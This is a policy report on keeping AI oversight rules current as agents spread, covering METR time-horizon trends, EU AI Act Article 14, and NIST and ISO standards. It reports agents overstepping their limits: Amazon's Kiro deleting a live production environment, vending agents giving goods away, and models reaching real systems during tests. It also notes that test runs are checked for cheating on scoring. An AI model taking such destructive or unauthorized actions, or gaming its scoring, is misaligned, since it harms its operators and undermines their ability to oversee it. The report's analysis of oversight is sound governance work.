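# Designing AI oversight rules that stay valid as capabilities change quickly

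## What an oversight rule consists of and how it goes out of date

Oversight rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are the laws, technical standards and company policies that set out what people must check, limit or report about an AI system. Examples include the European Union's AI Act, a paragraph about chatbots in a staff handbook, and a frontier safety policy, which is the framework an AI company publishes for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Many of these rules were written when AI systems answered questions and people decided what to do with the answers. Companies now also deploy systems that act on their own, and the old wording has to cover them too.

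The parts of an oversight rule usually go out of date at different times. Its definition of the systems it covers may still be sound when the records it produces no longer prove anything. Examining each part separately therefore helps in judging how long the rule will last.

### The parts of a rule

In an invented but ordinary case from 2023, a firm that sells kitchen equipment lets its customer service staff draft emails with an AI writing tool and adopts a half-page policy on the practice.

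| Part | What it settles | The firm's email policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems and uses the rule covers | Emails to customers that an employee drafts with the approved tool |
| Requirement | What someone must do or avoid | The employee reads and corrects the draft before sending it |
| Evidence | How anyone can tell whether people complied | The employee ticks a "reviewed" box; a manager checks fifty emails each January |
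| Trigger | The measured condition that switches a duty on | A draft that mentions a sum above €500 also needs a manager's approval |
| Change control | Which changes to the system need fresh approval | The IT department must approve a move to a different tool |
| Revision procedure | Who rewrites the rule, and when | The legal team rereads the policy each January |

Security auditors call a single required safeguard a control. Reading the draft and logging all administrator access to a server are both controls. The manager's January sample is a point-in-time assessment, which shows whether the system complied on the day it was examined. Change control covers changes to the system while the rule stays the same, and the revision procedure changes the rule itself.

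### When the assistant becomes an agent

The firm's tool is assistive AI, which means it produces a draft and a person decides whether to use it. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, with limited human involvement. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, make much the same distinction and add that agents plan and adapt their behavior over long sequences of actions.

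Suppose that in 2026 the vendor ships an update that lets the tool read a complaint, look up the order, write and send a reply, and issue a refund. The head of customer service switches the feature on. The change-control clause does not apply because the tool has kept its name and its vendor, so nobody notifies the IT department. The replies fall outside the rule's scope because no employee drafts them. A cautious lawyer might read the scope broadly enough to include them, but then somebody would have to read all 3,000 replies the tool writes each night before they go out. The "reviewed" box stays empty, or the software fills it in. The €500 trigger depends on a sum appearing in a draft, so it misses a €700 refund made through the payment system if the reply says only that the matter is settled. The legal team will not discover these problems until January.

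Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. There was no single bad output to catch, and even a diligent reviewer shown the discount messages one by one would probably have approved many of them. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. The Wall Street Journal also tried the setup at its headquarters, where the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A favorable assessment at Anthropic's offices would have been poor evidence of how the agent would perform at the Journal's.

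### Three ways a rule fails

A *coverage gap* occurs when a rule no longer applies to the system. The kitchen firm's policy has one as soon as nobody drafts the emails. The AI Act, though much longer, can have the same problem. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but most of its substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. That classification depends on a system's intended use or its role in a regulated product, and many agents may not qualify.

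A *wrong requirement* covers the system but has people check something that no longer matters much. If the firm extended its policy to the agent and tested each reply for spelling and tone, the agent could pass every month while refunding customers who had bought nothing. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness, which the AI Act uses as proxies for performance, are conceptually ill-suited to agents, though robustness comes closest to the real concern.

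An *impossible requirement* is one that nobody can carry out, though it may be aimed at the right thing. An example is requiring a person to read 3,000 emails a night before they are sent. A related doubt is whether the human-oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act can be met for systems designed to run without people.

The three problems call for different repairs. A coverage gap needs a new scope, and a wrong requirement needs a new test. An impossible requirement leaves a harder choice between inventing a workable method, accepting less assurance, and keeping the system out of use. The first two problems can persist for years, because a coverage gap produces no violations and a wrong requirement produces a clean compliance record. An impossible requirement tends to show up sooner, in backlogs or in approvals that take two seconds each.

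### Three designs

A *fixed checklist* is a set list of controls used to assess a system, usually at long intervals. The firm's original policy is a small example. Checklists are easy to follow and audit, and everybody knows in advance what will count as compliance. But they depend heavily on the drafters having correctly anticipated what kind of system would be assessed.

In the second design, *duties triggered by capability*, part of the rule applies only once a system can do a specified thing. The firm might have written in 2023 that any tool able to send messages or move money needs a spending limit and a named supervisor. That clause would have covered the 2026 update, provided someone tested for the ability. A capability threshold like this relies on tests and expert judgment. A compute threshold uses a simpler proxy, the number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point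 operations (FLOP). Triggers also go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, advised policymakers to provide for changing a threshold's value and replacing its metric.

*Continuously updated oversight* replaces the long interval with continuous evidence and frequent revision. The firm would record every refund as it happened, stop the agent when refunds passed a daily total, and let a small group amend the policy every few months. An organization can adopt either component without the other. Continuous evidence is compliance data that software collects automatically while a system runs. If the firm collects this data without revising the rule, it learns every hour how well it complies with a policy from 2023.

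### Why rules fall behind

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the general difficulty the pacing problem. ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) quotes the definition as "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation." In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant blamed gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and slow courts for leaving some problems with obsolete frameworks and others with no meaningful oversight, which correspond roughly to wrong requirements and coverage gaps. He prefers soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and other instruments without legal force, which can be changed quickly. Nobody has to obey these instruments, and Marchant grants in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that soft law is far from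 perfect, but defends it as the least bad option.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why writing rules earlier is not a simple solution. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's course is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but slow and expensive to change by the time the harm is plain, because people and businesses then depend on it. The American Academy of Actuaries, writing on the pacing problem, adds that a regulator who acts at the first sign of an innovation may waste the effort if the innovation fizzles, or may frame the rule too tightly or too loosely. Waiting also causes difficulty for the kitchen firm, because switching the agent off is no longer a small decision once the firm has moved half its service staff to other work. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to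 be mistaken. In an oversight rule, ease of correction depends largely on the revision procedure.

A drafter can also leave some of the content open. Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules versus Standards* distinguishes the two by when somebody works out what the law requires. With a rule in Kaplow's narrow sense, such as "read every draft before sending it," the lawmaker does that work before people act. With a standard, such as "take reasonable care that customers receive accurate emails," a judge or other decision-maker does much of it afterwards. (Kaplow's standards are not the technical standards that engineering bodies publish.) Rules take more work to write but less to interpret and apply, so they are worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. The reasonable-care standard would not have needed rewording when the agent arrived, but on the day of the update the head of customer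 service would not have known whether switching the feature on was allowed. A standard moves the work of updating from the drafter to whoever must apply it, who may lack the expertise to do it.

### The arithmetic of rule lag

Rule lag is the time from the assumptions on which drafters wrote a rule to the day the rule binds. Suppose some measured capability stands at C when the drafters fix their assumptions, and doubles every D months. After t months it stands at C × 2^(t/D). Setting t to the lag, L months, and dividing by C gives the growth that took place while the rule was on its way:

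growth factor = 2^(L/D)

The best-known source for D is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then gives an AI model tools and runs it six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating on the scoring. METR fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

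Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

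For D, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an account of METR's November 2026 update, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Four months is close to one of the figures in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), 131 days for models since 2023.

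The EU's high-risk duties date from an April 2021 proposal and, after a postponement, apply from December 2027, so L is 80 months. With D at four months, the factor is 2^20, or about a million. If a policy's owners revise it every six months and each revision takes effect at once, the factor is at most 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If each revision also takes three months to draft and approve, L rises to nine months and the factor to 4.8.

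The factor of a million may be too high, because lawmakers revised the 2021 text late in the negotiations to add a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. If we count from August 2024, when the Act entered into force, L is 40 months and the factor is about a thousand. This assumes that the negotiators updated every assumption, which is generous. The result also depends heavily on which period of METR's data is used to estimate D.

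| METR's trend | Doubling time | 80-month lag | 40-month lag | Six-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 5,500 | 74 | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 390,000 | 630 | 2.6 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 170 million | 13,000 | 4.2 |

For a lag that began in 2021, the series from 2019 is arguably the fairest choice, and it gives a figure in the thousands rather than the millions. METR's estimates for individual models offer a rough check. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore grew about 91-fold in 32 months. Over the same period, the 2019 trend would give 31-fold growth, and a four-month doubling time would give 256-fold growth.

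A long lag also magnifies any error in D. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size matters little over a six-month cycle. If D is within 10% of four months, the factor ranges from 2.6 to 3.2. Over 80 months, the same error gives a range from about 300,000 to nearly five million. So a drafter with a long lag cannot easily compensate by writing for the system expected on the day the rule binds. Such forecasts are difficult even over one year. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated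 AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

### Why task length is not risk

The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can reflect a larger or smaller gain in ability, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A thousandfold longer horizon does not make a model a thousand times more capable in general, let alone a thousand times more dangerous.

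The measurements are weakest at the top of the range, where rule-makers may most want them. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite. Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. A rule that switched on at a measured horizon of 40 hours would have required a measurement that the suite could not reliably provide. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

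METR's original tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The November update added tasks that require judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at that size, real work would lag by about five doublings, or some 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would lengthen D for everyday work and reduce the factor for the rules that govern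 it.

Harm also depends on what the system can access, how many copies are running, who is directing it, and whether anyone can undo the result, none of which a task suite records. The kitchen firm's agent didn't need a long time horizon to do damage, only access to the outbox and the payment system. Attaching the whole customer list to an email, for example, takes a person under a minute. For the same reason, the growth factor does not show how quickly any particular requirement will go out of date. A duty to keep a copy of every message sent would still work after a millionfold increase in task length, while the duty to read each draft stopped working after a single software update allowed the tool to send messages itself.

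## The EU AI Act's human-oversight duties applied to agents

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The duty applies to an agent only if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system and is classified as high-risk. The Act divides responsibility between the company that supplies the agent and the one that uses it.

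Suppose the kitchen-equipment firm from earlier subscribes to a general office agent that can read email and files, search the web, fill in calendars and send messages. The firm's HR manager gives the agent 400 applications for a warehouse job and tells it to pick the best ten applicants, invite them to interview and reject the rest.

### From definition to risk class

AI agents are AI systems under the Act. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) finds that agents satisfy every element. The autonomy clause covers both agents that ask before each action and agents that never ask, and an agent that changes a database is influencing a virtual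 environment. The European Commission's short answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* reaches the same conclusion and adds that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, so the Act's rules for models can apply alongside its rules for systems.

Meeting the definition brings few duties by itself. The Act bans certain manipulative practices and sets transparency rules for agents that deal with people, but the human-oversight requirements in Article 14 apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk either because it is part of a product, such as machinery, that needs a third-party safety assessment under EU law, or because its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. Point 4(a) lists recruitment and selection, including filtering applications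 and evaluating candidates.

Article 14's human-oversight duties probably would not cover the refund agent from the previous section. Nannini and colleagues place customer-service agents under transparency and data-protection rules, and treat them as high-risk only where they feed into credit or insurance decisions. Because Annex III classifies systems by use and not by how much they can do unsupervised, even an agent with access to the firm's payment system may fall outside Article 14.

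The office agent is a harder case because its vendor did not design it as a recruitment tool. "Intended purpose" means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class just by describing its agent differently. Staes-Polet, in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the nonprofit The Future Society, also called agents' high-risk status an open question.

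In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposed that a general-purpose system presented by its provider as broadly useful should count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales pages show the agent sorting CVs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) comments that this may set a high bar, since many providers of general-purpose AI openly market their products for HR and recruitment.

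According to the European Commission's draft chapter on Annex III, the HR manager's approval of the list would not take the agent out of the annex, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. Article 6(3) does exempt systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, among a few other cases. Converting all the CVs to one file format would qualify, but ranking them would not, because a shortlist appreciably influences who gets the job. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, for example by predicting their performance at work from personal data. The vendor also cannot classify the agent's CV reader, ranking module and calendar tool separately. The draft treats linked components as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together, and it expressly mentions agentic systems. The Commission's guidelines will not be binding even when final,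 since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Who is the provider?

If the vendor sells the agent for all kinds of office work, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system. The kitchen firm is the deployer, the organization that uses the system under its own authority. A third company may have supplied the underlying model.

The roles can change if the vendor has carefully excluded recruitment from all its materials. Under Article 25, a deployer that modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. Because its HR manager typed one sentence, the kitchen firm might then owe the Article 14 design duties for software it cannot redesign. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the amended Article 25 obliges the original provider to help the new one with documentation, known failure modes and technical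 access. But that obligation lapses if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, so the same exclusion that made the kitchen firm the provider would also remove the vendor's duty to help it.

It is uncertain whether a single instruction "modifies" an agent's purpose. Changing the purpose of software built for one job usually takes deliberate work, but the user of a general agent chooses a purpose with every request. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

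### What each oversight duty assumes

In the simpler case, the vendor is the provider. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the vendor must enable human overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate." Each depends on assumptions about how fast the system works, how well people can follow it, and whether they can undo what it does.

| Overseers must be able to | Speed | Legibility | Reversibility |
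|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Problems develop slowly enough to notice | Its limits are known, and anomalies are visible | Little assumed |
| Stay aware of over-reliance on its output | Someone considers the output before acting | They have something to compare it with | Little assumed |
| Interpret its output correctly | There is time to read it | There is a distinct output with a clear meaning | Little assumed |
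| Disregard, override or reverse its output | There is a pause before the output takes effect | Someone can tell which outputs are wrong | Reversing the output also undoes its effects |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Someone can react before the harm occurs | Someone can tell when to stop it | The system has a harmless condition to stop in |

**Understanding and monitoring.** Suppose the agent processes the 400 applications in 20 minutes, or three seconds each. A person who spent three minutes on each would need 20 hours. The HR manager could watch the run as a whole and might notice that the agent had rejected everyone from one town, but could not check individual judgments as they happened. The agent's limits are also hard to know in advance. Gardhouse and colleagues describe agents' performance as jagged, at or above human level on some tasks and very poor on others, so a good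 record in shortlisting accountants is weak evidence that the agent will shortlist warehouse staff well. The vendor may not know enough either, because it depends on the model's developer for information about the model's behavior. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's disclosure rules too general to support this kind of oversight.

Article 14 calls the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output automation bias, and mentions systems that provide recommendations in particular. The agent is such a system if it only gives the manager ten names. The manager can compare those ten but will not see the other 390 applicants, including everyone the agent wrongly rejected, without looking for them. If the agent also sends the letters, the manager's awareness of automation bias makes no difference, because the manager no longer has a recommendation to question.

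**Interpretation.** A credit score is a single number whose meaning the provider can explain in a manual. The office agent produces a shortlist, 400 emails, ten calendar entries and a record of the steps it took. It can also write a reason for each rejection, but someone would have to check whether that was the real reason. Gardhouse and colleagues note that people have a limited understanding of how agents reason and make decisions.

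If the agent stops at a draft shortlist, the manager can take a week to override it. If the agent emails the applicants itself, the manager can still reverse a rejection by writing to the applicant again, but the applicant may have accepted another job by then.

The Act does insist on a pause in one setting. Article 14(5) forbids deployers to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Job applicants have no equivalent protection in Article 14, so nothing in it expressly requires a person to approve a rejection before the agent sends it. (Data-protection law sets separate limits on automated decisions.)

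### Why a stop button needs a safe state

The last duty calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A circular saw is safe once its blade stops, and stopping a chatbot is nearly as simple because half an answer rarely hurts anyone. But an agent that stops halfway through a job can leave matters worse than if it had finished or never begun. If the office agent decides on applications one at a time and the HR manager presses the button after ten minutes, about 200 people will have had an answer and 200 will not. Some invitations may have gone to people whom later applicants would have beaten, and the agent may already have taken down the job advertisement. The manager then has to find out what the agent did and write to people again.

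Gardhouse and colleagues find a problem with each of two common tools. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, but somebody has to specify those events in advance, which will often be impossible for an agent in unfamiliar situations. A rollback returns the system to an earlier safe state, but there may be no such state to return to after an irreversible action. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) cites a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment. The deletion caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service, and a stop button would have helped only if somebody had pressed it beforehand.

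Providers can sometimes create a safe state by changing the order of the work. The vendor could have the agent rank all 400 applicants first, then place the letters in an outbox and send nothing until a person releases them. Stopping the agent before then wastes only some computing time. The Act's explanatory preamble supports this approach. The passage on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page states that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. Nannini and colleagues would likewise enforce limits on an agent's privileges outside the generative model, where the model's reasoning cannot loosen them.

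An outbox suits recruitment because a day's delay does little harm. It would work poorly for an agent that must respond to a network failure within seconds, or one that negotiates with suppliers and needs each reply before writing the next message. Even in recruitment it removes some of the benefit of using an agent, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the burden of oversight can undermine the reason for deploying one. But their claim that Article 14 presupposes a control framework "difficult to establish for AI agents in practice" is too broad, because it doesn't fit agents whose irreversible actions all come at the end.

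### What the deployer has to carry out

Article 14(3) allows the provider to build an oversight measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to implement. Suppose the vendor builds the outbox and, for recruitment, instructs customers to read 40 rejected applications from each run and have two people approve the final list.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the kitchen firm need not do all of this. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, but in their reading this duty does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. The monitoring duty in Article 26 requires only that deployers observe the system and suspend its use when risks arise. On this view, the vendor must design and explain measures that its customers may leave out, even though the customers are closest to what the agent does.

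Article 26 can be read more strictly. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to take technical and organizational measures to ensure that they follow the instructions. Paragraph 3 preserves their freedom to organize their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider." Protecting that freedom would be odd if deployers could ignore the measures. A firm that switched off the outbox against clear instructions would probably be in breach.

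Deployers would still have considerable latitude under the stricter reading. They need not carry out the measures the provider has already built into the software, and they can decide how to staff the rest. This is sensible because the provider cannot know how many HR employees its customer has. The Act requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using the system on them. None of these duties sets a minimum review time, so if two trained employees approved the final list in 40 seconds, it would be hard to say which paragraph they had broken.

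### Bounded systems with stable risks

Gardhouse and colleagues trace these difficulties to tacit assumptions throughout the Act: that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it, that its risks will stay fairly stable, and that clearly separate parties can each take responsibility for a share of those risks. They accept that these assumptions are workable for many conventional systems and arguably appropriate even for generative AI, but think they become brittle once a system acts and adapts on its own.

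The office agent is a difficult case for all of them. The vendor assesses it with access to email and a calendar, and a month later the kitchen firm connects it to personnel records and an outside background-check service. The agent may also remember that the HR manager passed over two people with gaps in their CVs, and begin to rank such applicants lower. If a rejected applicant complains, the rejection could stem from the model, the vendor's design, the records the firm connected or the manager's own behavior. The Act's provisions on bias have a similar weakness. They let providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but require them to delete it afterward. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent whose behavior keeps changing needs this check repeatedly.

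However, the Act treats assessment as ongoing. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks continuously, and Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. The criticism is more convincing about who can meet those duties. In most cases, the provider assesses its own system before sale, without a regulator's approval. After the sale, thousands of customers hold the information about connected tools and remembered preferences.

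### Is covering agents the same as governing them?

Nannini and colleagues view the drafting more favorably. The Act has no legal definition of an agent, which they consider deliberate. Lawmakers defined AI systems by function so that they would not have to amend the definition whenever developers changed the architecture. An agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. A provider should therefore begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory is a practical answer to the boundary problem, though it may become outdated after it is compiled.

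The Commission agrees that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents." It also observes that people use the term "agent" inconsistently and that its meaning is still evolving, which is a good reason not to have defined it in law. The definition that lawmakers adopted in 2024 also fits agents, which came into widespread use only later, so technology-neutral drafting has worked for setting a rule's scope.

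The Act's broad definition of an AI system covers agents, but its oversight requirements fit them less well. Article 14(4) refers to outputs, their correct interpretation and a stop button, all of which suit a person supervising a machine that produces one result at a time. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act.

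Despite their different starting points, both papers hold that the Act applies to agents and find that some agents will struggle to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues take this as evidence that the framework suits conventional AI better than agents. But one could equally say that the Act is working as it should when it keeps an untraceable agent out of recruitment. This second view is persuasive in the case of job applicants, because a bad ranking can deprive someone of a livelihood and the vendor has a workable alternative in an agent that ranks, waits and keeps its criteria fixed.

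A broader definition of AI would not help with the refund agent. Article 14 may still not require human oversight of it, however much money it can move, because the gap is in Annex III's list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add uses to that list, subject to conditions in the Act, but it would be adding them one at a time.

The rules for general-purpose models raise a similar problem. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports on the reaction in September after several companies' models had reached real systems during tests. A Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place," and the Commission maintained that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, answered that the Act is product legislation, built around events such as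 placing something on the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how far the powers of the AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, extend to a model still in testing. The rules can therefore cover a model from the start of training while regulators remain unsure what they can do about it before release.

### Guidance since summer 2026

Nannini and colleagues reported in April that the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission has since published a good deal about the Act, but apparently nothing that explains how an agent should meet Article 14. Its July guidelines, described in Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026), are about helping people recognize when they are dealing with AI. Its October study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026),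 is about how companies that develop the most advanced models should divide responsibility for risk among their own staff. The draft guidelines on high-risk classification discuss agents only to determine which systems are high-risk, and the Commission did not appear to have finalized them by early December.

Technical standards could fill the gap, because the Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it conforms to the EU's official "harmonised" standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists one such standard, on quality management, as published and the rest, including the one on human oversight, as still in development. In May, the first question on Gardhouse and Oueslati's list for the standards committee was how autonomous agents can meet the oversight duties.

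In its answer on agents, the Commission calls its considerations "only preliminary." The AI Office has invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security, and the Commission plans further guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements, which will apply to recruitment systems from December 2027. A vendor designing an office agent now has to decide for itself what counts as a safe state, and may have to redesign the product if the guidelines or the standard define it differently.

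## Standards and workplace policies written for chatbots

Article 14 may never apply to the kitchen-equipment firm, but a large customer or an insurer may still ask which AI standard the firm follows. Two common answers are voluntary documents from 2023. One is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidelines. The other is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that auditors can certify a company against.

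### What the general standards ask for

The NIST framework divides AI risk management into four functions. An organization assigns responsibility for AI risk and inventories its systems under Govern, then describes each system's purpose, users and limits under Map. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers deciding which risks to treat and when to switch a system off. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which lists twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions. Most of these risks concern what a model produces, such as confident false statements, obscene images or leaked personal data.

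ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to run a management system for AI, which means having an AI policy, assessing risks and effects on people, auditing itself and correcting the problems it finds. It sets no minimum performance for an AI system. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company that leaves one out has to justify the omission.

Both documents cover agents, and NIST defines an AI system in much the same terms as the AI Act. As with the Act, the difficulty is in the requirements.

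| Provision | What it asks for | What it leaves open for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, Map 2.2 | Document the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output | Which accounts the agent can open and how much it can refund |
| NIST, Govern 2.1 | Document who is responsible for AI risk | Whether the agent acts under its own identity, and on whose authority |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.6.2.8 | Keep event logs, at least while the system is in use | How to connect a refund to the email and the instruction that led to it |

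**Permissions.** A chatbot is limited mostly by what it knows, but an agent is also limited by what it can access. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each account only the access it needs. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply this principle when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The refund agent needs the payment system for some complaints and the courier's website for others. The firm can grant all that access at the start, which is more than most complaints require, or have someone grant it case by case.

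**Identity and delegated authority.** If the head of customer service logs the agent in with a personal account, the payment system will record that the head issued every refund the agent makes. Giving the agent its own account fixes the record, but employees may still be able to use the agent to exceed their own limits. For example, a junior employee who may refund up to €100 could ask an agent with a €500 limit for a €400 refund, and the payment system would approve it. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Booth and colleagues list delegation "on behalf of" a person among their open questions.

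**Chains of actions.** A customer writes that a mixer never arrived and gives a new address. The agent updates the address, sends a replacement and, after a second complaint, refunds the original purchase. Each step is within the agent's permissions, but if the claim was false, the customer now has two mixers and a refund. The log required by ISO/IEC 42001 would help an investigator who can match its entries across the email, warehouse and payment systems. Booth and colleagues also ask how to make such logs tamper-proof and tie each action to a person's authorization.

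### Does a missing word make a standard obsolete?

A standard that never uses the word "agent" may still apply to agents, because general duties can cover systems that the drafters did not have in mind. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to repeat its risk assessment when significant changes occur. An auditor could therefore fault the kitchen firm for letting its writing tool send messages and move money without a new assessment, even though the firm's own change-control clause did not cover the update. Under NIST's framework, an organization should also be able to deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. NIST meant the framework to be "use-case agnostic," so its lack of a chapter on agents is partly deliberate.

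NIST's security engineers also see much of the agent problem as an old one. *Back to the Future*, a NIST post from August 2026, describes people sharing their own passwords with agents, leaving long-lived access keys in unprotected files, and giving accounts far more access than the job requires. The post traces these habits to decades of poor identity management and argues that existing standards, such as OAuth 2.0 for delegated access, already provide many of the remedies. One reader commented that even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid, an organization can lose track of whether an agent is acting within its original authority. That objection applies to the mixer fraud, which better passwords would not have prevented.

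A recent change in federal terminology is another reason to distrust word searches. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." NIST renamed an existing project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* but did not change its earlier publications. The 2023 framework has not lapsed just because its title uses the old term.

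A more useful test is whether two competent auditors would ask for the same evidence. Under a general duty to manage risk, one auditor might accept the manager's January sample of fifty emails, while another might insist on a separate account with a spending limit. The 2023 standards give little help in choosing between them. Kaplow's distinction predicts this burden when drafters leave the content open, and here it falls on small firms with no security staff.

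NIST calls its framework a living document and is revising it, but a revision need not concern agents. In July 2025, for example, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

### US bank guidance that names agents and excludes them

Bank supervision shows that mentioning AI agents in guidance can leave them with less coverage. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. Under this guidance, a bank that used a statistical model to estimate loan defaults was expected to have independent people challenge the model's assumptions, compare its predictions with actual defaults, and record the model in an inventory.

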